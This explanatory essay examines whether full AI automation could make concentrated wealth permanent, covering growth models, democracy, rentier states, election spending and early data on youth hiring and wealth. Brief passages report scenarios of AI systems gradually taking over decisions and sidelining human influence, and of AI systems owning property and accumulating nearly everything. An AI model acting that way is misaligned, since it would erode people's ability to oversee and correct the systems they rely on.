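Accumulation could stop while workers still earn more than half of income, even if machines replace labour easily. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years' output and capital receives a third of income, which gives a return of 11 percent before depreciation. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, the return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 3.7 percent. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers require a further 3 percent, accumulation stops when the return reaches 8 percent. Capital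 per worker is then about three times its starting level, and capital receives 46 percent of income.

Fast progress raises the hurdle further by making equipment obsolete. Albrecht considers it plausible that the most advanced AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better chips appear. Adding 3 percent for waiting gives a hurdle of 33 percent. In the example, capital would have to become about nine times as productive before savers would want to keep accumulating it forever.

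Trammell and Patel cite a similar depreciation rate for AI chips. They also consider interest rates as high as 100 percent a year, and robots that could copy themselves within a year would easily clear Albrecht's hurdle. Obsolescence probably slows accumulation less than the 33 percent figure suggests. A chip that loses value because a better one has come out still computes as fast as before, and the money to replace it now buys more computing power. Albrecht is right, though, that an elasticity above one does not guarantee endless accumulation. Whether accumulation continues indefinitely depends on how productive machines become at making more machines, and on whether energy, land or materials run short.

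The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, objects that Albrecht is still asking how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario where it already has. This criticism is fair if the subject is full automation itself, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it. Workers who kept 30 percent of a much larger national income could save part of it and buy shares. The distribution of wealth would then remain more open to newcomers than if wages were negligible.

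### Demand for human work

People may also prefer to buy some things from other people, however capable machines become. Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the "relational sector". It includes concerts, but he thinks doctors are a better example. AI might do the paperwork and choose the treatment, while patients pay extra for a human to explain the diagnosis and comfort them. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print made by a human than for one made by AI. They offered much less for the human print when they learned that there were 500 copies, but their offers for the AI print didn't change.

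Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference of this sort could reverse his and Patel's conclusion. Let a person's satisfaction be

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is what machines provide, *L* is what human labour provides, and *e* is about 2.72. Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can never supply more than 1. But the amount of human work per person is limited, while machine-made goods can multiply until nobody cares about having more. With *L* fixed at 1, labour gets about 9 percent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5, and 99 percent when *K* is 10. People end up with so many machine-made goods that almost all their money goes on human company and performances.

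Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat consumer goods and capital goods as one product called output. Trammell separates the two. Robots could build more robots without human help, so capital would grow quickly, while consumers might still pay mostly for human services. Patel made a related point when he told critics that restaurants and sports would not delay building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star.

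Trammell nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero, mainly because machines will also produce new kinds of goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and will spend the rest of their income on singers. The prediction would have been wrong because people went on to invent cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original has fallen from over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today. The company controlled how much of it to make, but could not stop others from inventing new drinks. In a reply to Imas, Trammell adds that advanced AI would speed up the invention of machine-made alternatives.

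Time is scarce as well. A free ticket to a mediocre film is worth little to someone with something better to do that evening, and if machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down human performances even if they were free. Some people also never seem to have enough capital. They may want to live for centuries, win political influence or be the richest person. They save more than people who would rather spend on concerts, so their preferences shape a growing share of total spending. Even one such person could in principle drive capital's share to one.

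Nobody has good data on how much consumers would pay to keep humans in particular jobs, as Imas emphasised in the June interview. Trammell describes his own arguments as varying in rigour, and he told Patel that the effect of full automation on capital's share was ambiguous in theory, though he still expected the share to rise. Even a high labour share would not necessarily spread wealth widely, because if the money went to a few star performers, most people would still have little to save.

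### How long a family fortune lasts

In a 2022 model by the economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, inequality stays stable while individual families rise and fall, as in Bowles and Fochesato's model of inheritance. In the 2022 model, people's wealth grows until a random event, called a dissipation shock, wipes it out and leaves them with only their future wages. In a simple version where everyone earns the same wage, the long-run Gini coefficient of income is *c*/(2 − *c*), where *c* is capital's share of income after depreciation. The Gini is 0.20 when capital's share is one third, 0.44 when it is 61 percent, and 0.90 when it is 95 percent.

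This formula does not include the frequency of the shocks. When shocks are rarer, fortunes have longer to grow, but they grow more slowly because the return on capital settles at a lower level, and the effects cancel out. The frequency does determine how long each family stays rich. If 3 percent of families lose their wealth each year, a fortune lasts 33 years on average. If 0.3 percent do, it lasts more than three centuries, although the Gini coefficient is the same. As capital's share approaches one, the shocks become harder to recover from, because a family that loses its capital has almost no wages to start again with.

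Albrecht assumes that savers will eventually supply any amount of capital at one fixed return. In the model by Moll and his colleagues, owners hold more capital in the long run only if it pays a higher return, because shocks keep destroying fortunes. Automation raises that return, so part of the gain goes permanently to owners, and wages can stagnate even as output grows. They conclude that automation can account for some of the recent rise in inequality. But their model does not produce the endless spiral that Trammell and Patel describe, which would require some families to avoid the shocks and save more or earn more indefinitely.

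*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) asks when owners could pay for continued automation without anyone else's savings. For example, robots worth 100 might earn 40 a year and lose 30 to wear. Their owners can maintain the fleet by reinvesting 30 and expand it by reinvesting more. If they spend half their income, they reinvest only 20, and the fleet shrinks unless workers' savings make up the difference. "Breakaway" is the point at which capital and artificial labour generate enough saving to maintain and extend automation. Robots might be able to build other robots before this point, but their owners would still depend on savings from wages.

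### Conditions for permanence

Mowshowitz lists several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humans must go on owning most of the capital and be able to make sensible decisions about it when machines are far more intelligent than they are. Legal systems must respect private property on any scale, even the ownership of galaxies, which Patel and his critics discussed. Mowshowitz grants that extreme inequality follows from "basic math" if these assumptions hold and nobody redistributes much, but he does not expect them to hold. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would probably invest better than people and end up with nearly everything, so the heirs of today's billionaires might lose their wealth along with everyone else.

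Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects more generally, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that long-range predictions about AI combine many assumptions, each of which can change the result. A forecast that needs five independent conditions, each 80 percent likely, is only 33 percent likely to be right. The conditions in this case are not independent, since a government that protects very large fortunes may also refuse to tax them, so the probability could fall by less. Trammell and Patel say they only wanted to work out what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy. Their argument for that conditional claim is strong, but it gives little reason to think this future is the most likely one.

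It also does not show that the resulting distribution would be practically irreversible, meaning that no group that wanted to change it could. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because society would no longer need to reward people for hard work. But they add that investors could move automated factories abroad more easily than today's businesses, so a country acting alone might struggle to tax them. The elasticity of substitution also does not determine whether the owners could use their wealth to control the government.

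Further technological change could upset the distribution as well. A fortune invested in one AI company could disappear if a competitor made that company's product obsolete. An index fund would protect against this, but not against a change in the law. English landowners once used a legal device called the fee tail to stop heirs from selling the family estate, and most Western countries abolished such arrangements one to two centuries ago. Trusts written for an automated economy would likewise last only as long as courts enforced them.

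## Would concentrated wealth become politically impossible to undo?

An unequal distribution of wealth is practically irreversible only if politics cannot change it. A majority that votes down a wealth tax this year can pass one after the next election, unless by then it has lost the right to vote and has no other way to pressure the government.

Several writers argue that full automation would leave most people in that position. They claim that workers could no longer strike, governments would need fewer taxpayers and soldiers, the rich could buy the policies they want, and machines could put down revolts. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

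### Why owners accepted democracy

In a 2000 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites in the nineteenth century extended the vote to head off revolution. Elites could have offered poor relief instead, but they could have cancelled it once the threat had passed. Giving poorer people the vote made the promise of redistribution much harder to break.

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) summarises their account of why industry made this bargain more attractive. Peasants could divide a landlord's estate and keep farming it, but workers could not easily divide a car factory without reducing its output, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from the schools that voters demanded. Refusing reform became more dangerous too, because crowds gathered more easily in cities, mass armies gave commoners weapons,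 and unrest in one place could halt production in another.

A simple inequality shows what automation might change. Let *T* be what owners expect to lose to democratic taxes, *S* the cost of strikes and riots if they refuse democracy, *p* the chance of a revolution, and *L* what they would lose in one. Owners who care only about money accept democracy if

*S* + *pL* > *T*

Suppose *T* is 10 percent of the owners' income, *S* is 5 percent, *p* is one in ten and *L* is 80 percent. Refusing costs the owners 13 percent, which is more than *T*, so they concede. If they no longer need anybody's work, strikes cost them nothing. Refusing then costs only 8 percent, so they refuse. If automated policing also cut *p* to one in a hundred, refusing would cost less than 1 percent. *T* would probably rise as well. Garfinkel expects people without wages to demand more redistribution, because incomes would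 be more unequal, wealth would have little to do with merit, and seizing it would disrupt production less.

The most certain part of this argument is that people without jobs cannot stop production by striking. It is much less certain that democracy depends on strikes. Garfinkel points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred, and he thinks it will probably decline. But he concedes that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm and that many historical cases do not fit this one.

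The theory also explains why elites grant the vote, not why they would take it away. Owners who wanted to end elections in an established democracy would have to organise a coup or slowly take over the courts and the electoral system, and they could lose everything if they failed. The argument is therefore stronger for countries that are still autocracies.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

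In a December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine applied similar reasoning to governments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) He argued that modern states look after their people partly because they need skilled workers to compete with other states. Drago named the problem in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Drago and Laine (2025) developed it in a series of essays with the same title. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call states that depend mainly on income from such resources "rentier states". Their rulers have little financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens add little to government revenue.

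*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens influence the state by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, labour and military service. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more, although people tend to overlook it because they have never seen a state without it. If AI replaced these contributions, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and interpret laws too complex for voters to follow. The loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". Even the owners of capital might lose their influence if AI systems came to make enough of the decisions.

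Oil states offer the closest historical test. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept most of the money.

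Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them and might have won mass support, so they used oil money to win people over. Worldwide, oil-rich countries that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because welfare rarely buys off people who want their own state. Threats to governments without oil also had no such effect, because those governments could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

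Rulers who did not need their people's labour sometimes shared their income anyway, but mainly when they feared losing power. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that fear, and that rulers who had given in could later change their minds. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around.

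It is less clear whether oil makes governments less generous on average. Most studies find that resource-rich states do worse on health and education, but they usually compare countries with similar GDP per person. Because oil raises GDP directly, these studies end up comparing oil states with countries that became rich in other ways and often already had good schools. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

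Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds through public services and a public wealth fund. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. There is therefore some historical evidence that governments neglect their citizens when they no longer depend on taxing them, mostly from countries whose citizens had little power when the money arrived. Even those governments still needed human soldiers and officials, so none of these cases shows what would happen under full automation.

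### Money in elections

Rich people could protect their wealth without abolishing elections if they could reliably win them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying, donations and persuasion, and governments to become dependent on them. As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just when more people needed benefits. The government would have to "strike a deal" with the companies to tax them instead, which would give the companies power over government spending.

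Carvalho cites evidence that wealthy Americans already influence policy far more than the middle class or the poor. Researchers disagree about how much of this influence comes from donations. Stephen Ansolabehere and two co-authors, whom Carvalho also cites, argued in 2003 that most donors give as a way of taking part in politics and that donations seldom buy legislators' votes.

In a recent example, California's voters rejected Proposition 40 in November 2026. The measure proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on most of a billionaire's wealth, which opponents said would drive the rich out of the state (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). That was cheap for the people who stood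 to pay the tax, since it could have cost a single person with $10 billion up to $500 million.

Money did not determine every result. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. Some of them may have opposed the billionaire tax simply because they believed billionaires would leave. But ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact in future. This is lock-in rather than practical irreversibility, and the union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028.

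AI companies' backers have had mixed results in elections. The two leading networks of AI super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost. By late October, facing a backlash in both parties, the super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that their biggest bet in the general election then failed and that most of the Republicans they had backed lost. The evidence that wealth influences policy is good, but it falls well short of showing that wealth can defeat any majority, although much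 larger AI fortunes could change that.

### Machines that put down revolts

Governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits them. A government that badly mistreats the families and neighbours of its soldiers may lose the army's loyalty, and individual soldiers may refuse to fire. Police and military robots would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they grow.

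Some evidence supports the part about surveillance. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that unrest then fell. Chinese firms also export this technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. But human police still make the arrests, and no government has yet used machines to stay in power after its own soldiers refused to help. The claim that machines could replace soldiers therefore remains conjecture. It is also the most important part of the argument, because fear of revolt seems to have made oil-rich autocrats share their income.

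An automated army might not protect the rich, because whoever commanded it could take their property. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and a state-owned company later acquired the main part of his oil business. A dictatorship that nobody could remove might often redistribute fortunes to its own supporters, which could keep any distribution of wealth from becoming permanent.

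### Could extreme inequality stop growth?

Carvalho's paper is a verbal account of a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome. He thinks the expected surge in growth might never come in this scenario.

He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, so the government can tax the company's profit, the family's income, the employees' wages and the purchases. With sufficiently advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that cook, garden and grow food on its own land. It would no longer need to buy or sell much, so the government would have few transactions to tax. If many rich families did the same, GDP could shrink dramatically, and public services would lose their funding.

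Carvalho also thinks people could become less capable. In 2023 a Google DeepMind programming system went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85 percent of entrants. Students who hear such news may decide not to learn programming. The same system might then beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving, which would lead firms to replace more people and discourage still more students.

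Neither mechanism would necessarily stop growth. GDP mostly counts what people sell, so it would miss food grown by the family's robots, but the food would still exist. Governments could tax the factory and the land directly, as they already tax houses. A decline in human skills would reduce output only where machines could not do the work, and in this scenario they can do most of it. Carvalho's more conventional argument is that a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to innovate and may block newcomers. That could slow growth, but it needn't prevent a surge.

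His case about political dependence is stronger, and it doesn't require a few AI companies to dominate the market. Owners of capital would stop needing workers even if AI were cheap and widely available. One of his remedies is to protect ordinary citizens against a narrow elite by choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials.

### Votes and other sources of power

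Trammell and Patel claim that redistribution would become less harmful to society because it would no longer discourage work. Garfinkel draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same fact, arguing that if voters can redistribute wealth with less disruption, they will want to do more of it, which will give owners more reason to resist democracy. Less disruption doesn't determine whether voters or owners would win. Trammell and Patel add that people see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from wages, which should strengthen support for redistribution among those who can still vote.

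In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that a surviving democracy would tax large fortunes heavily enough to equalise wealth. Voters who now accept billionaires as a source of growth might lose patience with owners who did no work and lived forever. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is also fairly hopeful about rich democracies, where he thinks growth and the government's capacity to respond could offset rising social tension.

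Democracies already support many people who do not work. Pensioners cannot threaten to strike, yet Carvalho writes that the welfare state "cannot be dismantled" and gives Social Security, the American public pension, as his example. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that elites would abolish pensions once they stopped needing workers. But most pensioners used to work, and the people who pay for their pensions expect to receive their own later. A population that had never worked would have a weaker claim to support on these grounds and would depend more on its votes.

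Trammell and Patel suggest that power can also come from being "sufficient for destruction" rather than necessary for production. AI might let many people cause serious harm, for instance by engineering a virus, and society might find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym after work stopped keeping people fit. The comparison is optimistic because dangerous capabilities, unlike exercise, threaten other people. A government would have strong reasons to take them away, and most citizens would probably support it. Threatening to release a virus also gives power to whoever is reckless enough to do so, which is a poor substitute for a majority's power to change the law.

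### Signs to look for

Some evidence would fit almost any of these views. For example, a falling share of tax revenue from wages shows that a government depends less on workers, but not that it will neglect them. Drago and Laine suggest comparing how governments raise money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplied about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Tracking how public spending and political rights change as the sources of revenue change would be a more useful test.

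| Possible route | Signs that people are losing the means of change | Signs that they are keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| Lost strikes | Voting rights shrink in countries where strikes no longer stop production | Voting rights survive as strikes lose their force |
| Less need for taxpayers and soldiers | Governments replace wage taxes with taxes on AI profits, then cut schools and health care | Governments make the same change but keep or increase this spending |
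| Money in politics | Wealth taxes with steady majority support keep failing, and new rules make them harder to pass | Such taxes pass even when their opponents spend far more |
| Automated security | Small groups can command armed machines alone, and protests end without concessions | Courts and legislatures can stop the machines, and protests still win concessions |

Another sign is whom AI systems are built to obey. Alexander suggests that governments check whether the written instructions for AI models tell them to side with the company or with the elected government when the two conflict. He thinks such a rule would be easy for officials to get changed now but might have enormous consequences later.

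## What has AI done to jobs, incomes and wealth so far?

Full automation is still hypothetical, but AI has been in wide use since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Almost four years later, economists studying the United States, France and Canada had found no broad loss of jobs to AI. But American and French firms were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. In the United States, income and wealth had shifted towards owners of capital, though most of that shift happened before ChatGPT's release.

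### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divided occupations into five groups ranked by "exposure", an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do or speed up.

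Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 rather than 110, starting from 100). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

The 19 percent is a difference between two sets of occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent. Employment across all ages rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

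The losses also depended on how people used AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over. In occupations where users mainly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge gained through practice, which young workers have had less time to acquire.

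Pay changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young workers were not clearly related to their exposure to AI, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares. So far, AI seems to have kept some people from being hired rather than lowered the wages of those who were.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, but it persists when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The pandemic does not fully explain the gap either. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, and then they kept falling.

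Education is harder to rule out. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9 points. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates' jobs suffered for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it leaves out part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college.

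The ADP firms also differ from the wider economy, with more large employers and more exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the national American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The evidence of a hiring problem is therefore good for office work in the private sector, but much weaker for the whole economy.

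### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar gap in French hiring. The study combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers had a language model rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact. Translators and journalists were among the most exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations and that the gap narrowed with age.

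Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion that autumn. Its study, described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from 2006 to August 2026. The agency separated jobs in which AI is more likely to replace workers from those in which it is more likely to help them, and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures.

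| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent contracts ending, same period | −23% | −6% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

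In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI, the opposite of the French result. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, said it was hard to separate AI's effect from those of American tariffs, swings in immigration and the pandemic. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have hired too many people then.

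### Why the results differ

The French figures show how hiring can fall sharply while the number of employees barely changes. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees in exposed jobs and normally hires 20 and loses 20 each year. If hiring falls by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, it now hires 14.4 and loses 15.4. The firm shrinks by only one person a year, but applicants have 28 percent fewer openings. People may be staying in their jobs because they see fewer openings elsewhere. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

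Results also depend on the age group studied. In the American data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 points for workers aged 22 to 25, but about 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A study of everyone aged 15 to 29 could therefore miss most of an effect like this, because it combines new graduates with teenagers working in shops and people well into their careers.

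Even within Canada, the result depends on which people researchers count. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become slower to find work relative to those in less exposed ones. Statistics Canada instead measured the hiring rate in each type of job, starting its comparison in 2022. Its results could hold even if unemployed people were struggling to find work, because employers might be filling vacancies with people who already had jobs.

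Evidence from other countries partly supports the American and French pattern. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo found that firms had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring rather than by displacing existing workers. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar effects on young workers in Britain. Most of these studies compare exposed occupations with other occupations, so they can't detect an effect that AI has on both. For example, if AI helped the whole economy grow, it could create jobs for nurses and builders that would look like part of the background trend in these studies. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment. AI has probably made it harder for young people to start careers in some office jobs, but nobody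 knows how much of the gap it accounts for.

### Data centres, productivity and the stock market

AI has so far affected output mainly through spending on the computers that run it. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, attributes a third of American growth in 2025 to business investment in digital services and infrastructure. The economist Jason Furman estimates that AI contributed much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he calculated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent in total.

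Imports probably explain much of the difference. When an American company buys a foreign server for $100,000, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it again as an import, so GDP does not change. Furman notes that most of the money in the data-centre boom goes on imports. Americans own the servers and may profit from them later, but most of the income from making them goes to people abroad.

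Furman doubles his estimate to about 0.6 percent when he includes the stock market boom that accompanied the AI buildout. People whose shares have gone up tend to spend more, which raises output for as long as share prices stay high. Half of the total therefore depends on what investors expect AI to earn, and a crash could erase that half even if the technology worked as well as before.

A lasting rise in living standards needs higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). In Canada, firms that adopt AI tend to be more productive, but Statistics Canada links this to their investment in innovation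 and other digital technology.

The French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, somewhat fewer jobs, and no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, most of the gains will go to shareholders or the remaining employees rather than to customers.

### Who has become richer?

The labour share in the United States was already falling before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was above 60 percent until the early 2000s and about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists have blamed earlier automation, the decline of unions, imports and the growing market power of large firms. AI may have contributed, but only to the latest part of the fall.

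Wealth became more concentrated over a similar period. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1 percent of American households held about 23 percent of household wealth in 1989 and about 31 percent in 2025. Most of this increase also came before ChatGPT's release.

Rising stock prices can increase wealth inequality without anyone buying or selling anything. Suppose stocks make up a quarter of all household wealth, and the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of stocks and 30 percent of wealth overall. If stock prices rise by 20 percent, total wealth grows from 100 to 105 units and the top group's wealth from 30 to 32.7. The group's share of wealth therefore rises from 30 to 31.1 percent. If stock prices then return to their old level, its share falls back to 30 percent.

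The wealth figures alone are weak evidence of AI's effect, because interest rates and profits in other industries also move share prices, and an AI company's share price can rise years before it earns the profits that investors expect. The Federal Reserve's figures also don't separate AI companies' shares from others, so the best available guide to who owns them is the ownership of shares in general, which is extremely unequal.

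Ownership of the companies that develop the leading models is even narrower. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, while employees and other investors held the rest. Anyone with a pension fund that owns Microsoft shares therefore has a small indirect stake in OpenAI, but people with no savings have none.

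### How close is AI to doing whole jobs?

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, while two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

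A rise like this could have little effect on employment at first and a large effect soon afterwards. Suppose a company needs 100 projects that freelancers would do for $600 each, or $60,000 in total. It could instead have AI attempt every project for $80 each, including the time to check the result, and pay freelancers to do the ones that fail. If AI succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, this would cost $66,500, which is more than using freelancers alone. At 41.3 percent, it would cost about $43,000. On these assumptions, AI saves money once its success rate exceeds about 13 percent. The employment studies end between March and August 2026, so they would largely miss the effect of models released that autumn.

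The index is still a poor measure of the distance to full automation. Each project comes with a written brief and the files needed, whereas many jobs involve finding out what a client wants, working with colleagues and noticing problems that nobody mentioned. The index also leaves out physical work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that only 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely from home, so even a perfect score would not show whether machines could do most jobs. Full automation as Trammell and Patel define it would also require robots that can build and repair chip factories and power stations.

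### Cheaper AI and the people who use it

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than AI's effects on output have grown. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

Many people benefit from AI without owning any of it. A small business can get a contract explained or a website built for almost nothing, and GDP may barely reflect the gain because so little money changes hands. Competitors also soon offer the same performance for far less, which limits how much AI developers can earn from any one model and passes part of the gain from owners to users.

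But cheap AI doesn't replace the income people lose to it. A translator can now buy for a few cents what she used to sell for hundreds of dollars. She probably needs few translations herself, so she saves little, while her former clients save on all of theirs. If a client is a publisher that keeps its book prices the same, the saving becomes profit for its shareholders.

Using AI also gives her none of the rights of ownership. She receives no dividends, can't sell her access or leave it to her children, and has no vote on what the AI company does. The company can raise its prices or close her account. If the company becomes enormously valuable, she gains only as a customer, so her share of the country's wealth could fall even as AI makes her life easier.

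### What a few years of data can tell us about permanence

None of these changes is irreversible in practice yet. Firms could start hiring young people again, a fall in share prices could undo some of the rise in wealth inequality, and governments can still tax profits. The period is also very short by historical standards. On Allen's figures for Britain, labour's share of income fell for decades and then took until 1900 to recover, so an observer in 1784 could have learned little about how industrialisation would turn out.

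A few bad years can still affect people for a long time. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who left college during a recession earned less for about ten years than those who graduated in better times. Young people who miss a first job because of AI could suffer similar losses, and they may never make up the lost savings.

A hiring slump could also become harder to reverse if it lasted. Firms that stop training beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff. They might then hire beginners again or rely even more on AI. Relying more on AI would be a form of lock-in, because each year with few trainees would leave fewer people able to do the work without it.

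Later data should help to distinguish between the explanations. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic caused the American gap, it should shrink as students who were less affected leave college. If AI caused it, the gap should persist and perhaps spread to older workers as models get better at tasks that now require experience. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. They plan to update the main results every month.

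## Would poor countries stop catching up?

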